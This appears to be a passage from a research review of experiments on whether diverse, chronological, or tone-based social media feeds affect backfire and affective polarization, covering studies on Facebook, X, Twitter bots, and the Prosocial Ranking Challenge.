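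In the first experiment, 2,122 Americans gave their views on gun control shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. Some then saw graphs suggesting that gun control reduces deaths and assaults, some saw graphs suggesting the opposite, and the rest saw neither. Opponents of gun control did not become more opposed after seeing the favourable graphs, as they would have if backfire were common, and supporters did not become more supportive after seeing the unfavourable ones. The other two experiments gave the same result. People whose views changed generally moved toward the evidence. Guess and Coppock conclude that backfire is "the exception, not the rule". *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the published article, none of which changes this conclusion.

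An average shift toward the evidence can hide backfire in some people. If 70 people move one point toward the evidence and 30 move one point away, the average still shifts 0.4 points toward it. Their answers would also be more spread out than those of people who saw no evidence. Guess and Coppock report no difference in spread, but the figures in their 2018 manuscript are rounded too coarsely to rule out a small one.

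These experiments also differ from a political feed because the participants saw graphs from an invented academic article. An opponent of gun control may find a graph less provocative than a tweet by Nancy Pelosi. The same limitation applies to research on factual corrections. Guess and Coppock describe a project by Wood and Porter that tried 36 versions of an earlier backfire experiment on different issues and found backfire in only one.

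In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) tried to provoke backfire with partisan material. They asked 639 people to read a political article every other day for twelve days, submit its URL and write a short reaction. Liberals were asked to read articles on Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives to read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. Another 319 people were not asked to read anything.

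The researchers expected the articles to increase hostility toward the other side and to harden policy views among people with strong political identities, but neither happened. Hostility rose slightly toward people with opposing views on a few issues, but the increases were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the chance that some of the many outcomes would change at random. Trust in institutions, support for compromise and participants' well-being didn't change either.

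Six articles are a much smaller dose than 700 tweets, as Casas and colleagues recognize. The sample was also fairly small. A simple comparison of 639 people with 319 has a margin of error of about 0.13 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect Bail and colleagues found among Republicans. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow this margin, but looking only at conservatives would widen it. The experiment therefore makes a strong backfire effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one.

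Other field experiments have had similar results. According to Casas and colleagues, Guess and colleagues asked people to make Fox News or HuffPost their browser's homepage for a month and found no polarizing effect. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content for 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 election. Those users saw more cross-cutting content, but their attitudes did not measurably change in either direction.

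A survey experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the Republican reaction on Twitter reflects a general tendency for conservatives to react worse to opposing views. Participants saw social media posts with supportive or opposing comments beneath them, and the opposing comments made Democrats angrier and less curious than they made Republicans. The comments opposed the post and not necessarily the reader's own views, so this doesn't show that opposing views backfire more with Democrats.

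Together, these experiments suggest that backfire is uncommon and usually too weak to measure. None used both the same kind of sources and as many messages as the Twitter experiment, so its result could still be correct for people who see many messages from opposing politicians and commentators.

### A bot that agrees first

Opposing messages might repel people less if the messenger first wins their trust. *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading* (Yang, Qureshi and Zaman, 2020) tested this idea on Twitter users hostile to immigration. "Pacing" means starting by agreeing with someone, and "leading" means gradually shifting toward the position one wants them to adopt.

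The researchers created bots that posed as white men living in London. After tweeting about football and other neutral subjects, the bots followed people who had used phrases such as #CloseThePorts. The experiment included 1,336 people who followed a bot back. One bot argued for immigration in one tweet a day for three months. Another attacked immigration in the first month, expressed uncertainty in the second and supported immigration in the third. A control bot posted nothing. The two active bots also regularly liked the tweets of a randomly chosen half of their followers.

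Yang and colleagues counted how often the followers used "illegals", a derogatory term for immigrants. They didn't survey anyone. The table converts their counts into uses per 10,000 tweets.

| Period | Control | Arguing | Arguing with likes | Pacing and leading | Pacing and leading with likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Month 1 (pacing bot hostile) | 28 | 23 | 37 | 31 | 28 |
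| Month 2 (pacing bot uncertain) | 21 | 25 | 39 | 29 | 16 |
| Month 3 (pacing bot supportive) | 34 | 42 | 59 | 56 | 41 |
| Month after (bots silent) | 15 | 26 | 33 | 30 | 27 |

In the second month, followers used the word much less if the pacing bot liked their tweets than if the arguing bot did, but not significantly less than the control group, whose bot did nothing. Pacing and leading with likes may therefore have avoided a backfire without persuading anyone. When the pacing bot didn't like their tweets, followers used the word more than the control group in both the second and third months. After the bots stopped, all four treatment groups used the word more often than the control group and no longer differed significantly from one another.

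Yang and colleagues suggest that likes made the arguing bot's unwelcome tweets more visible but helped the pacing bot build trust. This is plausible, but the evidence is fragile. The statistical analysis treats each of about 1.4 million tweets as a separate observation, although only 1,336 people wrote them. The second-month result for pacing and leading with likes is based on 75 uses of the word, so a few prolific users could change it. The control group had just 107 people. Before the experiment began, the followers who would get no likes wrote almost twice as many tweets in total as those who would. This is odd for a random split and suggests that some very active users strongly affect the results.

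Counting how often people use the word is also an uncertain measure of opinion. Use of the word rose in every group in the third month, when a dispute over Donald Trump's border wall had shut down part of the US government. Someone who starts arguing about immigration more often will use the word more often, even if their views stay the same.

A platform could hardly copy the whole method, because the first month consisted of hostile posts, such as one about a Muslim driver accused of kidnapping passengers. It could copy the second month by inserting posts that express doubt or make moderate points, but Yang and colleagues don't know whether these would work without the hostile posts before them. Testing the second month's posts alone would be more useful for feed design than repeating the full sequence.

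### Random posts on a simulated platform

A platform could also avoid choosing a political direction by making part of the feed random. The University of Rochester's February 2026 press release, *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*, presents this as a modest change that could soften echo chambers. It quotes the study's first author, PhD student Adiba Mahbub Proma, as saying that with more randomness, users "become more open to differing views". *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, a post by the research group, ROC HCI, uses the same words and suggests that platforms could test such changes today.

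The underlying paper, *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024), gives less reason for optimism. It reports an hour-long experiment with 163 Americans on a purpose-built website. In each of five rounds, participants read a statement about spending money on climate change, rated it from 0 to 6 and explained their rating. They then read three other participants' answers and could revise their own. Finally, they looked at six people's answers and picked three people to follow.

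In the first group, the website recommended people with similar views, and participants saw the answers of those they had chosen to follow. In the second, it recommended people at random, and only one of the three answers shown in each later round came from someone the participant had chosen. Participants revised their ratings 22.9% of the time in the first group and 27.4% in the second. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a rate in the second group anywhere from slightly lower to about ten percentage points higher than in the first. Those who changed their rating tended to move toward the answers they had read, about equally strongly in both groups.

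The claim about openness is based on whom participants followed. In the random group, participants followed people whose ratings were an average of 1.5 points from their own, compared with 1.2 in the similar group. The website had shown each participant in the random group six people who were about 1.8 points away on average, so participants tended to follow those closer to their own view. In the similar group, everyone shown was about 1.2 points away. The random group followed a more varied set of people because the website offered them a more varied selection, and the result is not evidence that their tastes had changed.

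Random selection also exposes people to less disagreement when most people agree. The average initial rating was 3.9, on the favourable side of the midpoint, so a supporter of climate spending who read three random answers would often read three from other supporters. On a platform where one party is much larger than the other, adding random posts would do little to expose members of the larger party to opposing views.

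Proma and colleagues point out that a simulated platform lets researchers decide exactly which answers each person sees and ask for a private opinion straight afterwards. On Facebook or X, people may sound more stubborn in a public reply than they really are. Researchers can also isolate the effect of one selection rule by running the same website with different rules.

But the website lacked much of what might make opposing posts backfire or have no effect. The other participants were anonymous and had no party labels. There were no jokes, family photographs or football results to look at instead, and the experiment was too short for participants to tire of disagreement. Participants also influenced one another within each of the ten sessions, so the sample provides less information than 163 independent people would.

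The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a larger experiment in a controlled setting, where simple changes to how posts were sampled and ranked affected what about 1,500 participants came to believe. Experiments of this size could help researchers discard poor rules for selecting posts cheaply, but a rule that works when people have to read every post may fail when they can scroll past some of them.

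## Experiments that remove agreement or switch off the ranking

Experiments by Levy and by Bail and colleagues added opposing posts to people's feeds without changing the rest. During the 2020 American election, a team of academics and Meta employees changed the whole feed instead. In one experiment they ranked posts from like-minded sources lower, and in another they switched off the ranking algorithm. Neither change had a measurable effect on people's political attitudes. A later experiment on X suggests why switching off an algorithm might not change people's views even if the algorithm has already shaped them.

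### Demoting like-minded sources

Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 American Facebook users. About half kept their ordinary feed. For the rest, Facebook ranked down everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups, including non-political posts such as holiday photos. The demotion ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and was the strongest Facebook could apply without leaving some feeds nearly empty. Participants didn't know which group they were in. They answered surveys before the demotion began and again in November and December, while it was still running.

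| Share of posts seen | Ordinary feed | Like-minded sources demoted | Change in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% | −0.77 (−0.80 to −0.75) |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% | +0.43 (0.40 to 0.46) |
| Sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% | +0.68 (0.65 to 0.71) |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% | −0.15 (−0.18 to −0.13) |
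| Sources that repeatedly post misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% | −0.10 (−0.13 to −0.08) |

Most of the posts that replaced like-minded ones came from sources on neither side. Ordinary feeds averaged 267 posts a day and altered feeds 255. Multiplying these totals by the shares in the table suggests that the demotion removed about 51 like-minded posts a day and added about 16 cross-cutting posts and 23 from sources on neither side. Nyhan and colleagues had expected something like this, because people follow few accounts from the other side and many that have nothing to do with politics.

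Most of the 16 extra cross-cutting posts probably weren't political either. If 7% of them were, as in the median American feed, participants saw about one more political post a day from the other side. Levy's participants saw two or three extra posts a day from opposing news outlets, and the bots in the Twitter experiment retweeted 24 messages a day. So Nyhan and colleagues changed the feed as a whole far more than the earlier researchers did, but probably added less political disagreement.

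The altered feed nevertheless scores very well on the diversity index. Among sources on one side or the other, the like-minded share fell from 72% to 56%. For a feed with two parties, that raises Φ from 0.80 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect balance. These scores are for the average feed, and the average of individual users' scores would be lower. A platform could therefore report a nearly perfect Φ after adding about one opposing political post a day.

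Uncivil posts fell only slightly, by about 1.2 a day. The fall means that the like-minded posts that disappeared were on average less civil than their replacements, so some of the hostility in a feed comes from people the user agrees with.

Participants also resisted the change a little. They were more likely than people with ordinary feeds to comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to engage with a given cross-cutting post.

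### What size of effect the experiment excludes

None of the eight attitude measures that Nyhan and colleagues had chosen in advance changed significantly. Two were affective polarization and ideological extremity. Three covered how consistently people's issue positions, opinions of groups and choice of candidates matched their ideology, and the other three covered beliefs about the election and its rules.

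Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and their data rule out effects larger than about 0.1 in either direction. The eighth estimate, for candidate choice, was less precise. It was 0.056 toward *more* partisan consistency, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.001 to 0.111. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 or more on every measure.

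On the feeling thermometer, 0.12 standard deviations would be 3.6 degrees if the gap between the parties has a standard deviation of 30 degrees, as in the earlier example. An improvement of that size would be worthwhile, so it is useful to rule it out. But few feed experiments produce effects that large. A referee for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an experiment led by William Brady, wrote that effects of algorithms on attitudes in the field are usually much smaller than 0.10, and cited Levy's 0.03 to 0.06 as one of the larger effects. An effect the size of Levy's would be well within the bounds.

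The evidence against even a small effect on affective polarization is stronger than the bounds suggest. Nyhan and colleagues report that their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.019 standard deviations on this measure. The bounds are probably wider because they apply to estimates weighted to represent all Facebook users, and weighting makes estimates less precise. An effect the size of Levy's would probably have shown up among the participants.

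Levy's figures also predict a visible effect. Levy estimated that raising the opposing share of partisan news by 33 percentage points, to an even split, would narrow the thermometer gap by 3.94 degrees. Nyhan and colleagues raised the cross-cutting share of partisan posts by about 16 points, which on Levy's figures should have narrowed the gap by about 1.9 degrees, or 0.06 standard deviations, but apparently didn't. The most likely explanation is that Levy's estimate is for news, and that a cross-cutting friend's non-political posts, such as holiday photos, have much less effect than an article from the other side.

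An average effect of zero could hide opposite reactions in different people, such as those the BEBA model predicts for moderates and entrenched partisans. Nyhan and colleagues looked for such differences by ideology, strength of ideology, political knowledge and how one-sided the person's feed had been, among other things. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that none of the 272 subgroup estimates was statistically significant. Subgroup estimates are less precise than the overall result, so modest differences could still exist. But there was no sign that people with the most one-sided feeds benefited more than others.

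This is some evidence against Sunstein's account of group polarization, in which people become more extreme because they hear so many arguments for their own side. Participants with the altered feed saw a third fewer like-minded posts, about 92 a day instead of 143, and apparently didn't make up for it by reading more like-minded media elsewhere. But if a person needs to hear an argument only a few times, 92 posts a day may have the same effect as 143.

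The experiment also ran during the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign and its aftermath, when opinions may have been unusually hard to move. Nyhan and colleagues decided for ethical reasons not to make any feed more one-sided, so they can't say whether adding like-minded posts would polarize people more than removing such posts depolarizes them.

### A feed in order of time

In the same months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton University, 2023). Guess told Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that the team chose chronological order partly because it is a simple rule that everyone understands, and that campaigners had meanwhile begun to propose it as a policy.

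*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Facebook's chronological feed reduced the share of like-minded posts from 53.7% to 48.1% and the share of cross-cutting posts from 20.7% to 18.7%. Because both fell by about the same proportion, the like-minded share of posts from partisan sources was 72% with either feed. The experiment therefore barely tests whether diverse exposure moderates people, but it does test what happens when a platform stops choosing posts by predicted engagement.

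Several other things changed at the same time. Iyer reports that content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. According to Grossmann's interview with Guess, political content also became a larger share of the feed, and people spent less time on the platform. Some of these changes might increase polarization and others might reduce it, and Guess said the net effect was hard to predict. Northwestern University (2026) describes a similar improvement in tone on Bluesky, where a chronological feed showed people less contentious content than one that maximized engagement.

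After three months, people with the chronological feed were no less polarized in their feelings or their views on issues than people with the ordinary feed. They also knew roughly as much about the news and were about as likely to vote.

A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. It too lowered the shares of both like-minded and cross-cutting content, to 51.1% and 19.7%, and had no detectable effect on polarization. Participants without reshares also knew less about recent events, which Guess attributes to most of the political news in a Facebook feed arriving through reshares. This supports one part of the model by Vendeville and colleagues, in which reposting largely determines the political content of a feed.

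### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Facebook changed the comparison group's ranking algorithm while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

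This matters most for misinformation. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which suggested that Facebook's ranking protected users from it. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day and overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes had caused a drop of that size throughout the experiment, Facebook's normal algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The true figure is uncertain because the experiment started almost six weeks before the election and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

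*Science*, which had published the original article, printed the critique with an editorial. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial said that the emergency measures may have influenced the article's conclusions. Courthouse News reports that the original researchers replied in an online letter published alongside the critique. Their article had warned that a different ranking system might give different results, but readers could not have known from this that the system had changed during the study.

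The argument then widened to whether academics should do such research with Meta at all. González-Bailón and Lazer, who both worked on the project, agree in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025) that companies have too much power over access to data, but reject the charge that the researchers let Meta control how they coded their variables. The preprint *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, as calling the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but also as saying that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

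The critique had no data on people's attitudes, only on what they saw, so it doesn't show that the results on attitudes are wrong. It does suggest how the chronological experiment could have missed an effect. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed unusually calm, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a gentler algorithm than Facebook normally uses.

This problem affects the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues less, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes presumably applied to both. The comparison between the groups is still fair, but it measures only the effect of demoting like-minded sources while Facebook was already trying to reduce tensions.

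### Switching X's algorithm on

The Meta experiments could only remove the algorithm, because everyone in them already had it. In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of followed accounts. About a quarter of participants in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) were already using the chronological feed, so the experiment could switch the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The researchers worked without X's cooperation and paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had mostly or always stuck to their assigned feed.

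The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers in the first four rows mean a shift to the right.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (95% confidence interval) | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
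| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects on political views.

If an algorithm's effect depended only on a person's current feed, switching the algorithm off should have changed the combined measure by about −0.12. The estimated change was +0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 inferred from the P value, so a full reversal is very unlikely.

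Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm changed whom people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did (27% against 22%) and fewer by news organizations (11% against 27%), and it slightly favoured conservative posts. People who had been switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that if these people went back to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The confidence interval, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, is wide because few participants installed the browser extension that recorded their feeds.

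Suppose a woman who uses the chronological feed tries the algorithm for a month and follows an activist she discovered through several funny posts. When she switches the algorithm off, she still sees the activist's posts. Someone who has used the algorithm for years may follow dozens of such accounts, and will still follow them after a researcher switches the algorithm off.

The weak point is that participants had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were a little older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the two groups similar in these respects and still found the asymmetry. But people who change a default setting may differ in ways that the researchers didn't measure, and might also react differently to what the algorithm shows them. A cleaner test would switch chronological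 users to the algorithmic feed, wait, and then randomly switch half of them back.

### What the asymmetry means for short experiments

A short experiment that removes something from a feed measures the effect of removing it after people have been exposed to it for years. In the chronological experiment on Facebook, participants kept the friends, pages and groups they had collected while Facebook's algorithm was making suggestions, so the null result is compatible with the algorithm having strongly influenced them earlier. Guess pointed out to Grossmann that three months is long for a social science experiment but short compared with more than a decade on Facebook.

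Gauthier and colleagues' explanation applies less well to Nyhan and colleagues' Meta experiment. Demoting like-minded sources affected posts from accounts people already followed, so old follows could not keep shaping the feed as before. Past exposure could still matter if it had left people with settled opinions that a change of feed doesn't undo. Nyhan and colleagues looked for one sign of this, a larger effect among people who had joined Facebook more recently, and didn't find it. But even recent members may have settled their opinions before September 2020, and the researchers recommend longer experiments and experiments on new users.

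Researchers who test inserting posts should therefore record whom participants follow as well as what they think. The inserted posts disappear from the feed when the insertion ends, but their effect could continue if they led participants to follow someone from the other side. A survey at the end of two months would then miss most of the benefit.

Opposing posts probably would not often have this lasting effect. In the X experiment, the shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly moved in either direction, although the algorithm also raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, but the pattern suggests that a feed changes people most when it shows them more of what they were already inclined to accept. A shift to the right also usually moves a Republican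 further from the middle.

Affective polarization did not change in any of these experiments, even on X, where opinions about current issues did. Levy, by contrast, found slightly warmer feelings but unchanged opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the parties change more slowly than views on a war or a criminal case. They also cite an experiment on X that did change affective polarization, by moving posts up or down according to whether they expressed anti-democratic attitudes and hostility toward the other party.

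## Selecting posts by tone and cross-party approval

The experiment on X that did change affective polarization tested an alternative to the third premise. On this view, people come to dislike the other party because they read so many hostile posts, and posts from the other side help only if they are civil. If this is right, a platform should choose posts by their tone or by whether people in both parties value them.

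The two views lead to different changes to the same feed. Suppose a Democrat mostly sees other Democrats calling Republicans fascists. A diversity policy would add posts by Republicans, while a policy based on tone would remove the insults and might replace them with nonpolitical posts, such as recipes.

### What bridging-based ranking rewards

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can disagree productively or cooperate. Bridging-based ranking gives more weight to how much a post is expected to contribute to this goal, and less to predicted engagement.

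A platform can't measure that contribution post by post, so it needs a substitute. Ovadya and Thorburn consider diverse approval particularly promising. A post has diverse approval when people who normally disagree with one another approve of it. This differs from majority approval. On a platform where 80% of users are Democrats, a post that every Democrat likes and every Republican hates has 80% approval but no diverse approval. Diverse approval also doesn't require agreement. A Democrat may value a Republican's account of running a small business and still want to raise business taxes.

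X uses diverse approval to decide which Community Notes, the corrections that users write, appear under posts. According to *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the system under its earlier name, people of different political affiliations found the notes the system selected more helpful than those selected by a baseline algorithm without bridging. So software can find text that both sides value, but this result doesn't show whether reading such text makes people less hostile.

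Ovadya and Thorburn question whether exposure diversity is a valid substitute, partly because Bail and colleagues found that it backfired among Republicans. Later experiments have mostly failed to find backfire, which weakens this objection. Ovadya and Thorburn also acknowledge that the evidence for diverse approval is limited. Puppy videos win approval across party lines without improving political debate, and people who write posts could learn to produce "bridging-bait". Posts expressing a prejudice that many Democrats and Republicans share against a third group would also score well.

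### Scoring an insult and a personal story

Suppose two posts by Republicans could appear in a Democrat's feed. One reads, "Democrats are idiots who hate this country." In the other, a man writes that the last tax rise nearly closed the petrol station his father ran, but that he understands why his neighbours voted for better schools. Both posts are cross-cutting, so the diversity index Φ counts them equally.

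Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested a ranker (a ranking algorithm) that would separate them. It relies on classifiers, which are programs trained on human ratings to estimate how strongly a text shows some quality. The score is

bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Bridging is the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Persuasion, which here means manipulative rhetoric, is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Toxicity is the average of general toxicity, insults, identity attacks and threats. The table applies the formula to invented classifier scores between 0 and 1, and adds a neutral post about polling hours.

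| | Insult | Personal story | Polling hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Persuasion | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Score | −0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The story ranks first and the insult last. A simpler ranker in the same experiment, which uses only the bridging average, would also rank the story first, but the insult would tie with the post about polling hours because neither shows any of the six qualities.

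Another ranker estimates diverse approval. A language model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Republican and the average Democrat would find a post. The ranker keeps the lower of the two numbers so that one party's approval can't make up for the other's dislike. If the insult's predicted ratings are 4 from Republicans and 1 from Democrats, its score is 1. If the story's are 4 and 3, its score is 3, which is just enough to qualify.

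Selecting by tone and selecting by cross-party approval can lead to different choices. A courteous, well-reasoned case for banning abortion would score well on tone, but the model might predict an approval rating of 5 from Republicans and 2 from Democrats, so the post would be rejected for low cross-party approval. Selecting by approval may therefore remove some of the disagreement that Sunstein wanted people to encounter, while selecting by tone mainly removes rude disagreement.

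Neither method accounts for the author's party. A Democrat's insult about Republicans would score about as badly as a Republican's insult about Democrats. A platform could apply either method perfectly and still show a user civil posts only from their own party.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the tone hypothesis during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers had 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X install a browser extension that could rearrange the "For You" feed as it loaded.

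A language model gave each political post one point for each of eight attitudes it expressed: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust, social distance from opponents, and biased evaluation of politicized facts. A post with at least four points counted as hostile. The bare insult above might get only one or two points and keep its place in the feed.

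The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension altered treated participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced the number people saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised the number by 23%. The inserted posts matched the reader's own politics, so a Democrat saw more posts attacking Republicans.

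Participants normally saw about 158 posts a day, and about 17 of them (10.6%) were hostile. The first experiment therefore removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day, and the second added roughly 4.

A day after their experiment ended, participants who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other experiment, participants who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79). Each result is barely statistically significant. But the experiments used different people and separate control groups, and both effects went in the predicted direction, so chance is a less likely explanation for both results together than for either alone.

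Surprisingly, adding 4 posts had about as large an effect as removing 15. If the effect were proportional to the number of posts, the additions would have cooled feelings by only about 0.6 degrees. The confidence interval includes that value, so the true effect of adding hostile posts may be much smaller than the estimate.

Hostility explains the colder feelings better than like-mindedness does, although the extra posts also made feeds slightly more like-minded. Nyhan and colleagues removed about 51 like-minded posts a day from Facebook feeds, but only about one uncivil post a day, with no measurable effect on feelings. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi similarly argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that changing people's ideological exposure often does little, whereas reducing animosity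 has a measurable effect.

One of the Facebook results fits the tone hypothesis less well. The chronological feed cut uncivil content almost in half, but people's feelings about the parties didn't change. In a typical feed, however, that cut removes only about four uncivil posts a day, and the chronological feed also contained more political and untrustworthy content. The tone hypothesis could still be right if hostility has to fall further before feelings change, or if the eight attitudes matter more than rudeness.

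Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants to rate their feelings while they used the feed during the experiment. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, by about 5 and 4 points on a 100-point scale, but these differences had disappeared by the survey afterwards. About three quarters of all participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

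The final survey asked how warmly participants felt toward the other party but not toward their own, so the researchers couldn't calculate a change in the gap between the two. Participants' feeds were also unusually political, averaging 32% political content after the researchers excluded people with less than 5%. The median American Facebook user's feed is about 7% political, so an ordinary feed would have far fewer hostile posts to remove.

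### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested five rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three through a competition among researchers and picked the other two themselves. A browser extension intercepted the first few dozen posts each time a participant opened a feed and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned an altered list. The main sample was 9,386 Americans who kept the extension for at least a week. About 1,400 people used each ranker, and about 2,700 in the control group kept the platforms' own ranking.

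The researchers measured affective polarization with an index that combined the feeling thermometer and questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The table shows each ranker's effect on this index in standard deviations, with confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Negative numbers mean less polarization.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
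|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 reliable and ideologically varied outlets, up to 15% of posts | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reordered posts and comments by the full tone formula | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) |
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments by bridging qualities only | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) |
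| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) |
| All five together | | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) |

The tone rankers moved posts by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50. They left photos and videos without captions in place because they couldn't score them. Challenging Stereotypes looked for posts such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for slavery, or news that Texas was producing more solar energy than California. It was based on the idea that people dislike the other party partly because they think its members are more extreme and more alike than they really are.

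When the results for all five rankers are pooled, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The average gap in the control group was about 40 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare the change with a long-term rise in American polarization of about 0.6 degrees a year. By that measure, the change would equal two and a half years of the rise.

About half of the narrowing seems to have come from cooler feelings toward people's own party. Warmth toward the other party rose by 0.025 standard deviations and warmth toward the participant's own fell by 0.028, although neither change was significant on its own. If the 1.5-degree narrowing was split evenly between the two, someone who had rated their own party 75 and the other 35 would now rate them about 74.2 and 35.7. Losing some enthusiasm for one's own party may be healthy, but most people would expect a less polarizing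 feed to reduce hostility toward the other party.

The 1.5-degree narrowing equals 0.042 standard deviations of the thermometer gap, compared with 0.027 for the index. The index apparently gives a lower number because it averages the changes in feeling toward the two parties, whereas the gap adds them. The confidence interval for the thermometer result runs from a narrowing of 3.0 degrees to a widening of 0.1, so only the combined index is significant at the usual 5% level.

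### Ten outcomes and one control group

Before the experiment, Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes and planned to pool the five rankers. Affective polarization was one of the ten, listed fourth in Beknazar-Yuzbashev's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), after mental health, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about the other party's support for violence. The other outcomes included empathy with the other party, political knowledge, and how people used and experienced the platforms.

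Besides polarization, only platform use and users' experiences changed significantly. The estimates for well-being and empathy were close to zero. Support for partisan violence was 0.020 standard deviations higher, with a margin of error of about 0.035. It was worth checking because Ovadya and Thorburn cite an intervention that reduced partisan animosity but increased support for violence. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, appeared to rise by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, assuming the researchers reversed the answers, since 100 on their question meant that "you can't be too careful".

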